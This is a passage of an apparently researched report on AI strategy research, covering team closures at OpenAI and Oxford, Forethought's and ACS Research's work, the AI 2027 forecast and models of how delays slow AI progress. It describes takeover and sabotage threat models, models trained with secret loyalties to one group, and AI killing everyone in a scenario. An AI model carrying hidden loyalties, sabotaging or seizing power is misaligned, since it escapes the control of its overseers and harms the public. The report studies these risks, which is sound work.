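The timing suggests conflict. AGI Readiness ended in a year when many safety staff left and sources described rushed testing, and Achiam left as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Brundage's complaint about publishing limits also points to conflict, since a company has most reason to restrict papers that could embarrass it. But neither he nor Achiam described a dispute over particular advice. Their silence is weak evidence against one, since departing employees may have reasons to be polite.

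Ball's appointment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because OpenAI knew he was a critic when it hired him, and he kept his job after calling for an end to the race. But OpenAI labels his essays as his own views and has no obligation to act on them. It can tolerate an essay against racing more easily than a memo that would delay the next model, so his continued employment is weak evidence of how executives respond to such a memo.

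The second explanation fits economic research best, because that work went to a named executive with clear responsibility for it. The evidence is weaker for the rest of Brundage's work. Any project that moved to mission alignment lost its team again about 16 months later, and Campbell had looked for a post where she could continue her work and found none.

The history of one subject, the concentration of power, doesn't fit either explanation well. AGI Readiness was especially concerned about it in 2024, and Ball made it the founding concern of Strategic Futures in August 2026. If OpenAI had wanted to drop the subject, it would hardly have let a new team start with it. If other teams had been studying it thoroughly in the meantime, there would have been less need for a new one. The simplest explanation may be that these teams depended on their leaders. AGI Readiness closed when Brundage left,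 mission alignment closed when Achiam changed jobs, and Ball brought his own interests when he arrived.

The examples of Google DeepMind and Anthropic show that strategists can have a lasting effect when they write rules that other staff must follow, but not whether those rules survive once following them requires a large sacrifice. Karnofsky's best-documented success was removing a promise that could have required such a sacrifice from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company knows whether an equally good argument for making a new promise of that kind would have succeeded.

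Better records could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If conflict ended the teams | If the work moved to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Former members' jobs a year later | They have left or work on something else | They still study the same questions, with time set aside for them |
| Advice that would delay a release | Executives adopt it less often than equally good advice that costs nothing | Executives adopt it at least as often as before the closure |
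| Events before the closure | A dispute over a release or a publication | A wider reorganisation that also merged teams with no safety role |
| Access to release decisions | Former members lose it | Former members keep it or gain it |

The record of advice would be the most useful if someone also judged the quality of the advice, since executives may reject a costly recommendation because it is bad. Brundage told OpenAI's executives and board where he thought the company was unprepared for AGI. A dated list of those gaps that records which ones OpenAI has closed, and who closed them, would show whether the company acted on his advice after his team disbanded.

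## Independent strategy groups after the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2023 to 2026

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the oldest university base for strategy research, on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. According to FHI, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

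Open Philanthropy had promised FHI more than £10 million in 2018, so the institute did not lack donors. Anders Sandberg, who wrote its final report, blamed the closure on a clash between a group that liked to move fast and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it still took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Sandberg also thought that FHI had put too little effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford. The university said only that it regularly reviewed how to organise its research.

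In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist remarks in an email he had written in the 1990s. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email can't have started the dispute, though it is very unlikely to have helped FHI's case.

### What FHI claimed, and where its people went

In its closing statement, FHI said it had helped to start many ideas and fields, including existential risk, longtermism, AI alignment and AI governance. It also listed narrower concepts that strategists still use, such as the "unilateralist's curse". If ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous result and only one chooses to, the result still gets published, so the outcome depends on whichever laboratory most overestimates the benefits.

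The claim about AI governance is easy to support, because GovAI began as an FHI programme. The claims about existential risk and alignment are weaker. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before he founded the institute, and Yudkowsky was writing about what people now call alignment before FHI opened. FHI can fairly be credited with giving researchers in these subjects salaries and a respectable institution, but not with inventing the subjects.

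Bostrom now works independently through a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Toby Ord stayed at Oxford, in its AI Governance Initiative, and Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Jan Kulveit leads ACS Research in Prague, and Fin Moorhouse joined the research nonprofit Forethought. Many others had left years earlier for GovAI, Google DeepMind or Open Philanthropy.

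Oxford's Global Priorities Institute closed too, in 2025. Its philosophers and economists had studied how to compare the world's problems, and wrote mostly for academic journals. In 2024 it published a research agenda that 80,000 Hours still recommends. William MacAskill, one of its founders, also went to Forethought.

The work therefore moved from the university to nonprofits. 80,000 Hours doubts that this is much of a loss for research on AI strategy, because academics and people working alone rarely get the feedback or access to decision-makers that a dedicated organisation can offer. But nonprofit staff don't have tenure, and a nonprofit that loses its main donor can close faster than a university department.

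### Forethought, ACS Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk

80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. It had around ten staff in 2025 and has offices in Oxford and Berkeley. In *Careers*, Forethought compares its style to that of FHI and of Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team, from which it hired Tom Davidson. It has no house views, and researchers largely choose their own questions. It asks them to take strange ideas seriously and to be extremely concrete about what might happen. Its research ranges from AI-enabled coups to who should own resources in deep space.

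Its best-known output is MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They start from the growth of research effort. In their estimate, each unit of computing power does about ten times as much AI work as it did a year before, and the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. The total amount of AI work therefore grows about

10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

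Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast. This has little effect on total research effort while AI's contribution is small. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress could then take less than a decade.

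Parliaments and courts would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that might arrive in that decade, such as new weapons, seizures of power, the legal position of digital minds, and claims to territory in space. They argue that people can't leave all of these problems to the superintelligent systems that will exist by then, because some decisions come earlier. For example, advice on preventing coups would come too late if a faction had already used AI to take over a country. Their estimate of speed is easier to dispute, because many fields depend on experiments, factories and clinical trials, which extra thinking can shorten only so far.

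Forethought says one of its employees works on getting its research used, by helping AI companies check their models for secret loyalties (hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group), commenting on company policies, and drafting legislation with think tanks. It doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Other strategists do use its work. When ChinaTalk asked how China would respond to a slowdown in American AI, it named Forethought's Avi Parrack among the people whose slowdown proposals it built on.

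ACS Research studies how systems of many people and AIs behave. Its main strategic output is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors. They argue that people could lose control of the future without any AI rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does those jobs more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it, and the institution then has less reason to serve people. People who lose influence in one area are also less able to resist losing it in others. Those who have lost their wages, for instance, have less to spend on politics.

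Nineteen months later, Dean Ball made much the same argument about governments in his first essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. The argument about tax and soldiers is an old one in political science, so he could have found it there. 80,000 Hours says macrostrategy partly motivated efforts to measure disempowerment by AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, focuses on the worst outcomes, those involving suffering on an enormous scale. Its most influential strategy document is probably Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Clifton asked what would happen if rival groups had AI systems bargain for them. Such systems might make threats and carry them out, even when both sides would have preferred a deal. He proposed studying how to build systems that can make believable promises and avoid escalating conflicts.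 The centre now calls its macrostrategy work "strategic readiness".

These groups depend on grants and donations and hire very few people. According to 80,000 Hours, employers in this field care much less about degrees than about whether an applicant can notice which questions matter, work on them for months without knowing whether the answers are right, and write clearly. Only academic posts require a doctorate.

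### Starting again at Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities had built one AI strategy group, which became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and turned mostly to policy. In early 2026, Rethink Priorities set out to build another, starting with one position. Its advert, *AI Strategy Team Lead*, offered $120,000 to $200,000 a year for remote work, with applications due by 8 February.

The new lead would look for gaps in the field's work on transformative AI, write short analyses for funders, policymakers and founders, and help start new projects. The lead would also find and keep funders and, in time, manage a team of analysts. Applicants needed experience of strategic research on transformative AI or a related area of policy, and good judgement under deep uncertainty. They did not need management experience, but they had to be ready to manage people.

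This is a lot for one person to do, since a lead who spends the first months raising money for analysts' salaries won't have much time to work out what the analysts should study. The team had not published anything when 80,000 Hours released its review in April, two months after the deadline, but this is little evidence about its quality so soon after the hiring round. Publications may also be a poor measure of this team, since the advert puts nearly as much weight on founding projects as on research.

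### Ways into the work

People who want jobs in strategy research have more places to learn than they did in 2017, when Carrick Flynn could tell them only that the best evidence of talent was having already done the work. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, runs a stream with Forethought. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre where Forethought has its American office, offers paid fellowships of a few months, some in strategy. The Future Impact Group and the Foresight Institute also run fellowships, and BlueDot teaches a course called AGI Strategy.

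80,000 Hours suggests starting with a shorter test, in which people pick a question and spend 10 or 20 hours on it. It also recommends trying governance or technical research, where people find out sooner whether they were right. Muehlhauser estimated in 2013 that a newcomer needed months of regular conversation with insiders before anyone could judge them. Funded fellowships with mentors now provide roughly that.

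However, training places can't create permanent jobs. In the summer of 2026, the only job at Forethought with an application deadline was in operations, and researchers could only register their interest.

### Who read *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is also small. Six people signed its plan *AI 2040*, and six signed its forecast of November 2026. It became famous in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and produce superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build systems it can trust, and a few people end up with enormous power.

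Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he worried that China would continue. He had evidently understood the scenario's account of a race with China, but he did not draw the conclusion Kokotajlo's group hoped for. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the scenario in his newsletter.

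In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that he now expected AGI later than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such forecasts, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Krishnan's complaint is the clearest sign that the scenario mattered to a policy official. Marcus also argued that American policy had been built around AI 2027, and that the scenario served as marketing for companies that wanted investors to think AGI was close.

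Krishnan's anger suggests that he had taken the forecast seriously, but Marcus does not connect it to a particular decision. Officials had been talking about an AI race with China for years before April 2025. If the scenario did strengthen that talk, it helped spread the attitude it warned against.

### How the forecast has fared

Marcus's obituary for the forecast was early. The project's dates moved later and then back again.

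| When | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo thinks AGI will probably take until about 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six think one will probably arrive in 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher, in the group's definition, is AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. The main reason for the last change was METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the doubling in the company's pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is what 80% of a doubling comes to if the causes multiply:

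2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

That put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and at the low end the real world would probably be behind the scenario.

The forecasters then tried several ways of projecting the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
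|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

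The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these methods rely on recent evidence from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said the debate most urgently needed better evidence, and far more of it.

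The update also counted against the group's own model. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even Kokotajlo's version. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this and were still unsure why the model had been wrong. The scenario has therefore held up better than the more careful forecasts that later replaced it, but it could still prove badly wrong because its most dramatic events are all still in the future.

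Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they do lie far ahead. He compared the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. He attributes the difference to benchmarks, which favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier.

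Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because he thought what it had released was not detailed enough, while METR studied only Anthropic. So both could be right, either because Anthropic is ahead or because AI can speed up well-specified tasks but does not yet help much with messier ones. If the second explanation is correct, the date depends on how soon AI learns to handle the messier tasks. Opinion has nonetheless moved towards the forecasters. According to thezvi, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

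### How six weeks became two to three days

The AI Futures Project assessed Anthropic's delay with the same model whose predictions had just been far off. Eli Lifland used it to reach a median estimate of two to three days for the postponement of dangerous capabilities.

The model simulates a leading AI company as a loop:

1. The company's computing power grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to AI progress.
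2. Computing power and better algorithms together give "effective compute", which determines how good the company's AI is at coding and at "research taste", meaning the judgement to choose experiments worth running.
3. Human and AI coders use part of the computing power to run experiments, and better taste gets more out of each one.
4. The results improve the algorithms, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. That raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

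To run it, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate how many times as fast programmers work with AI, subtract one, and find how often the remainder doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After four doublings it is 8, and they work nine times as fast. The forecasters extend this trend until the speed-up is as large as they would expect from AI that could replace the programmers.

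They also assume that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves research taste by three standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average researcher and the best of 700.

Delaying pretraining interrupts very little of this loop. Staff keep running experiments and improving algorithms, and they keep refining existing models through post-training, the later stages of training that follow pretraining. When the new run starts, it uses everything they have learned in the meantime. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days costs

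42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

This is far simpler than the project's simulation, but it shows how a six-week delay can produce such a small number.

The estimate depends on whether the next big training run is the bottleneck. If dangerous capabilities need a larger pretrained model, and experiments can't make up the lost time, delaying the run by six weeks could delay those capabilities by nearly as long. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) addressed this question the day after Lifland's estimate in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a response to a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on a limit to how well their models predict text in pretraining. They thought it was unclear how much of any further progress required better pretraining, but plausible that existing models were already good enough for post-training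 alone to produce a superhuman researcher.

Larsen and colleagues also warned about "overhang", the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. A company that has kept discovering better algorithms can catch up very fast once it starts training again, and anyone who steals those algorithms can use them in the meantime. They still supported Pachocki's limit, but preferred that it also restrict algorithmic research.

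### Why a two-week wait does more than a six-week delay

Anthropic's 14-day wait affects the loop directly, because it withholds each new model from the researchers who would build the next one. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei wants in law would delay a superhuman researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

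Others could check this because the project had made its model public. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, his proposed law would delay superintelligence by about a third of a year.

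Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, so their agreement shows that he used it correctly but not that the model is right. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one of the model's main assumptions. He divided research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at scale, which a company can measure and train for. The other is judging whether a good score means that an AI model is more useful, which is much harder to measure. When he let the second skill improve by only half a standard deviation a year, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything was February 2029, compared with June 2027 at the original rate of three standard deviations a year.

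Nobody has measured that number well, and it moves the date by 20 months. It matters less for Lifland's comparison of the two measures, because the 14-day wait affects more of the loop than the pretraining delay does in any version where AI does much of the research. The ranking is much more reliable than a specific estimate such as two to three days.

The estimate also covers only part of what Anthropic did. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that the company was moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, put the number at more than 100, on top of dozens who had already moved, and reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving these researchers may slow Anthropic more than postponing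 the run does. The security fixes could also reduce the danger without changing the date, if they stop someone from stealing the model.

The AI Futures Project judges small measures as an advocate of larger ones. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who thinks it will take many years to make AI safe will find almost any company's voluntary delay too short. Even so, Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and praised it as practice for longer ones.

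AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had set out the group's preferred options in August. One was to make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% to do and publish safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Another was to bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research, a wait about 20 times as long as Anthropic's.

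A third was to cap the risk of catastrophe that each company could impose, at perhaps 1% a month. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of disaster would reach 40% in about 17 months. The 1% figure came from an example with made-up numbers, since the group was highly uncertain about the real ones. In the example, risk assessors put the chance of AI taking over at 75% if companies raced at full speed, and thought a risk limit could reduce it to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. In August the group considered a risk limit the best system in principle, if regulators had time to prepare. By December it argued against relying on one for now and wanted limits on computing power, which inspectors can count.

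## Whether strategy work is still neglected in 2026

Forethought, the AI Futures Project and the other independent strategy groups each have about ten people or fewer. In its career review, 80,000 Hours guesses that "only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, and gives this as one of the main reasons to join them. It doesn't say whom it counted. Because "dozens" is imprecise, the calculations here use both 36 and 60.

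The size of the whole field is better documented. In September 2025 an analyst used an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each employed. The estimates came to about 600 FTE in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. Strategists would therefore make up

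36 / 1,100 ≈ 3% or 60 / 1,100 ≈ 5%

of the field.

The total has some obvious errors. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The analyst counted 25 FTE at Cambridge's Leverhulme centre, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader expected undercounting to matter more, because many academics work on AI safety at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. If that reader is right, strategists make up an even smaller share of the field.

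The same list is a rough check on "dozens". It puts Forethought at eight full-time-equivalent staff, and the AI Futures Project, ACS Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk at five each, for a total of 23. 80,000 Hours also names places where people do some strategy work, including the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures and the Future of Life Institute's Futures Team, as well as independent researchers such as Bostrom and Eric Drexler. Including them, 36 is a reasonable guess. A count of 60 would probably have to include people who spend much of their time on something else.

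A wider definition changes the answer a great deal.

| Who counts as a strategist | FTE | Share of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the four groups above | 23 | 2% |
| "Dozens", read as 36 | 36 | 3% |
| "Dozens", read as 60 | 60 | 5% |
| Those 60, plus a tenth of the time of the other 440 non-technical staff | 104 | 9% |
| Everyone at organisations the analyst classed as research or forecasting, plus the AI Futures Project | 186 | 17% |

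The figure in the last row is too high because it includes many people who study chips, ethics or Chinese policy and seldom compare high-level plans. The "tenth" in the row above is only an illustration, because nobody has surveyed how those staff spend their time.

Strategists' share of the field doesn't seem to have fallen much since 2022. The same analyst estimated that the whole field had 400 FTE that year, and one expert guessed that fewer than 20 people worked on strategy full-time, or at most 5%. Since then the field has grown 2.75-fold, while the number of strategists has grown at least 1.8-fold if there are now 36, or at least threefold if there are 60. But the 2022 guess left out people working alone, so some of that growth may come from the change in definition. Farquhar's 23% for 2016 can't extend the comparison further back, because it is a share of spending under a much broader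 definition.

### A fall from 67% to 6%

A dataset published in 2026 appears to show a collapse in strategy work. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant. The category "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% from 2024 on.

| | 2005 to 2013 | 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
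| Events, leaving out grants and other payments | 9 | 82 |
| Share in foundations and strategy | 67% | 6% |
| Number in foundations and strategy | 6 | about 5 |
| Number per year | 0.7 | about 2 |

The number of events therefore fell only from six to about five, even though the later period is less than a third as long. The percentage dropped almost entirely because everything else grew, especially technical research and government action.

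The rise in the yearly rate is no more reliable. The compiler searched recent years in far more detail than early ones and warned that the counts measure what went into the dataset, not how much happened. The events are also very unequal, since the opening of FHI, which employed people for 19 years, counts the same as a single paper.

Some of the events aren't about strategy. The category combines macrostrategy and forecasting with agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and value learning, the study of how a machine could infer what people want. The early six seem to be the founding of four institutes that worked on global risks, the founding of MIRI, and MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013, which was a move away from strategy. One of the later events is MIRI's decision in 2024 to give up technical research for communications and policy, and another is probably the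 closure of FHI. A count that includes both openings and closures can't show whether a subject is growing.

Strategists may have founded and published less after their peak in the mid-2010s, though the evidence is weak. The dataset has ten macrostrategy events from 2013 to 2016, or 2.5 a year, compared with about two a year for the whole category since 2024, even though the compiler searched the later years more thoroughly. The headcounts are better evidence about staffing, and they show that the group grew but stayed small.

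### What another strategist would add

A small field isn't necessarily too small. The usual argument for joining one assumes that returns diminish in a particular way, with each doubling of effort adding the same amount of value. An extra person's contribution is then proportional to

importance of the subject / number of people already working on it.

If strategy and technical safety were equally important and equally easy to make progress on, an extra strategist would add about 17 times as much as an extra technical researcher, because there are 36 strategists and 600 technical researchers. Strategy would be as good a choice for the next recruit even if it were worth only 6% as much as technical safety.

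That gives strategy a large margin, but only if more research would make progress and other people would use the results. If Max Daniel was right that general strategy research had already found most of what it reliably could, the headcount may be low simply because people noticed.

80,000 Hours argues that strategy work has already been useful because it widened the range of AI risks that people prepare for. The field first focused on misalignment, but people now also work on other risks, such as the use of AI to engineer pandemics. Covering more risks is sensible because nobody knows which will prove most serious. However, 80,000 Hours says only that macrostrategy "partly" motivated the change, and biologists and security officials had their own reasons to worry about engineered pandemics.

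### Are advocates and organisers scarcer?

An American advocate of AI regulation, whose group had failed to get money from most of the field's large donors, argued against hiring more researchers. The advocate used job titles on public websites and LinkedIn to count 202.5 full-time-equivalent staff doing research on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 doing advocacy, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The list of names is private, so the figures are hard to check.

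The argument rests on an analogy with building houses. One surveyor greatly helps a thousand builders, because a good layout saves them all time. If only two people are building, neither should survey full-time, because there is so little work to speed up. Similarly, research helps to change the law only by making advocates more effective, and a field with fewer than 60 advocates can't use 200 researchers. Strategists are even further from changing the law, since their work may help someone compare types of policy, and that person then helps someone else draft a bill, which a third person promotes in Congress.

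This is a strong objection to strategy research that aims only at legislation. But strategists also write for technical researchers, grantmakers and people founding organisations, so the builders in the analogy are the whole field. The field has 36 strategists and about 30 other people for each of them. Thirty is far fewer than the thousand builders in the analogy, but far more than the single builder left when one of a pair surveys full-time. The objection then depends on whether those 30 people take any notice of the strategist's work. A favourable ratio doesn't guarantee that strategists are useful, since Open Philanthropy closed its priorities team partly because the grantmakers already knew their subjects better than the team did.

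Organisers are also scarce. In April 2026 two organisations that train people for AI safety jobs reported, partly from conversations with about 30 senior leaders, that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs such as programme manager or chief of staff often attract hundreds of applicants but at most five qualified ones. They expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven programmes for other roles to train about 300. They also thought the field had more good ideas than people able to carry them out. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were announcing a new programme for generalists, but the imbalance is large.

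Those fellowships mainly train technical and policy researchers, so the figures don't show a surplus of strategists. The two shortages also overlap. The same organisations say a good generalist needs an independent understanding of the field and must spot opportunities that an outsider would miss, and so must a strategist. Grantmaking combines the two jobs, and a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that between 30 and 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide, which is about the same as the number of strategists. Someone who could do either job therefore has no reason to prefer strategy based on headcount, and as a grantmaker they could act on their own conclusions.

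### Is the plan already known?

In February 2026, Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar of Forethought rejected another objection, that people broadly know what to do and only need to do it. They pointed out that nobody had settled, for instance, whether AI systems short of superintelligence could pose a serious risk of seeking power, or which of society's checks and balances would stop working once AI did much of the work of government and business. Someone has to predict those failures before they happen, because the institutions may be hard to repair afterwards.

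Events later in the year support them. The AI Futures Project grew warier of risk limits between August and December, and Lifland and Amodei still disagree about a pause. These people have thought about the subject for years and have much the same evidence. If the plan were already known, they would disagree mainly about how to carry it out.

The objection holds for some measures. Almost everyone in this debate wants better protection for model weights, and an engineer who can provide it doesn't need to wait for strategists to agree about a pause.

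### Feedback, jobs and part-time strategists

80,000 Hours accepts that strategists get little feedback from the world and that very few organisations employ them. Colleagues can supply some of the missing criticism. In a reply to Lizka Vaintrob's *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a colleague wrote that Forethought staff comment on one another's drafts and exchange detailed feedback with their managers every week, and review each other more fully at every retreat. Most of Forethought's pieces also have more than one author. Vaintrob seems to have wanted more feedback than this.

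Such criticism catches gaps in an argument, but colleagues who share a mistaken assumption about AI are unlikely to notice it. Forecasters are better placed to discover such mistakes. The AI Futures Project learned from METR's measurements in November that its model had been wrong. Strategists can test their broader arguments in the same way by attaching dated predictions to them. For example, someone who thinks companies will abandon safety promises under competition can predict which promise they will abandon first, and by when.

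The shortage of employers is harder to answer, because the 17-to-1 advantage applies only to a person who gets a strategy job or a donor who creates one. A well-qualified applicant who displaces another adds only the difference between their contributions. Organisations also need experienced people to supervise newcomers, and even technical safety groups, which are much larger, struggle to find them. Ten new strategists would double the size of Forethought, and its senior staff probably could not give each of them the attention that makes working there better than working alone.

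The field may also have plenty of strategy work, done by people with other job titles. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, has written plans for dealing with misalignment at different levels of political will. Someone who builds controls for AI systems knows what resources those controls require and how they fail, the kind of detailed knowledge Daniel thought strategists needed.

The advocate's case against part-time advocacy also applies to part-time strategy. Ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on something put in the hours of one full-time worker, but they each get less practice and rarely follow a long argument to the end. They also tend to study strategy within their own subject. A specialist in AI control has good reasons to compare ways of controlling AI, but little reason to ask whether the next million dollars should go to preventing coups instead. If strategy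 is neglected, these comparisons between subjects are probably what is missing, and the headcounts don't measure how many people make them.

### Could AI systems do this work instead?

If AI will soon answer strategic questions better than people can, a donor might do well to wait. In *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, Hadshar asked which questions people can safely leave to AI and which they need to work out themselves. She worried about people leaving too many or too few questions to AI. Among the questions people should keep, she distinguished those that AI systems might answer badly or unsafely from those that people ought to decide even if AI could answer them well.

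The question came from a retreat session that Vaintrob ran with Cotton-Barratt's help. In February 2026 the three of them gave a fuller answer. Cotton-Barratt had modelled a similar trade-off at FHI a decade earlier.

Their argument has four steps:

1. There are more open strategic questions than people have time to answer.
2. At some point, AI and wider public interest will greatly increase the amount of strategic research the world can do.
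3. Research done now on a question that could wait until then may turn out to be worth a hundredth as much, or less, because so much better work will replace it.
4. Strategists should therefore concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before then, and on making the later AI research arrive sooner or go better.

They called the time before the increase the early period, and defined it as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They guessed that this would take about five years, but thought anything from 18 months to 15 years was possible. They also assumed that AI would improve fairly continuously, so small upheavals would usually come before large ones of the same kind. If AI jumped to superintelligence almost overnight, there might be no time to hand over the postponed questions.

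For subjects that mainly concern very advanced AI, they would postpone a question unless someone can show why it is urgent. They apply this rule to each question separately, so most subjects have some questions to work on now and some to leave for later.

| Subject | For people to study now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
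| Alignment | The dangers of systems that fall short of superintelligence | How to align a superintelligence that arrives in a world otherwise like today's |
| Seizures of power | Coups and concentrations of power that could happen soon | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
| Space | Basic concepts, and who might need to agree | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
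| Digital minds | When they might exist, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to different kinds of statement by AI systems about themselves |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will exist before anyone needs the deals | What goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal instead of committing sabotage |

A question can be urgent because the problem may arrive early or because an early choice may be nearly impossible to undo. Governments may also take years to agree, and the three doubted that everyone would quickly defer to strategic advice from AI. Some theoretical work has to happen in sequence, so a thousand AI researchers starting late could not make up the lost time.

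They also made an exception for work on basic concepts, such as whether to treat a group of people and AI systems working together as one agent or many. AI might learn to reason well with existing concepts before it can devise better ones. If so, a good concept developed now would improve much of later AI research. One reader was sceptical, because this kind of work is the slowest and the hardest to judge.

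Their rule counts against much of what strategists now do, including some of Forethought's own research on space, but it doesn't imply that the field needs fewer strategists during the early period. One reader acknowledged the argument's influence, replying that they now thought they had made major mistakes in choosing what to work on and expected to reread it throughout 2026. This is evidence of influence only on one researcher's intentions.

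### How much to discount work that AI might replace

A commenter accepted the reasoning but thought it should lower the priority of later questions without ruling them out. Let V be the value of a piece of research if AI never helps with the question, and p the chance that AI does at least 100 times as much work on it in time. Using exactly 100, the research is worth about

(1 − p) × V + p × V/100.

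This comes to just over half of V at p = 50% and about a ninth of V at p = 90%. A strategist's best topic is often more than twice as valuable as the next best, so a 50% chance of being replaced isn't always a reason to switch topics.

The commenter then asked how a whole field should divide its effort. Under the same assumption about diminishing returns as before, the number of people on each of several equally important questions should be proportional to the chance that AI won't take it over. Suppose 32 strategists have three such questions, and AI has a zero, 50% and 90% chance of taking them over. The strategists should split in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.1, with 20 on the first question, 10 on the second and 2 on the third. More than a third would still be working on questions that AI might take over. That is much more work than the brief first look that Vaintrob and her colleagues had recommended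 for most postponed questions.

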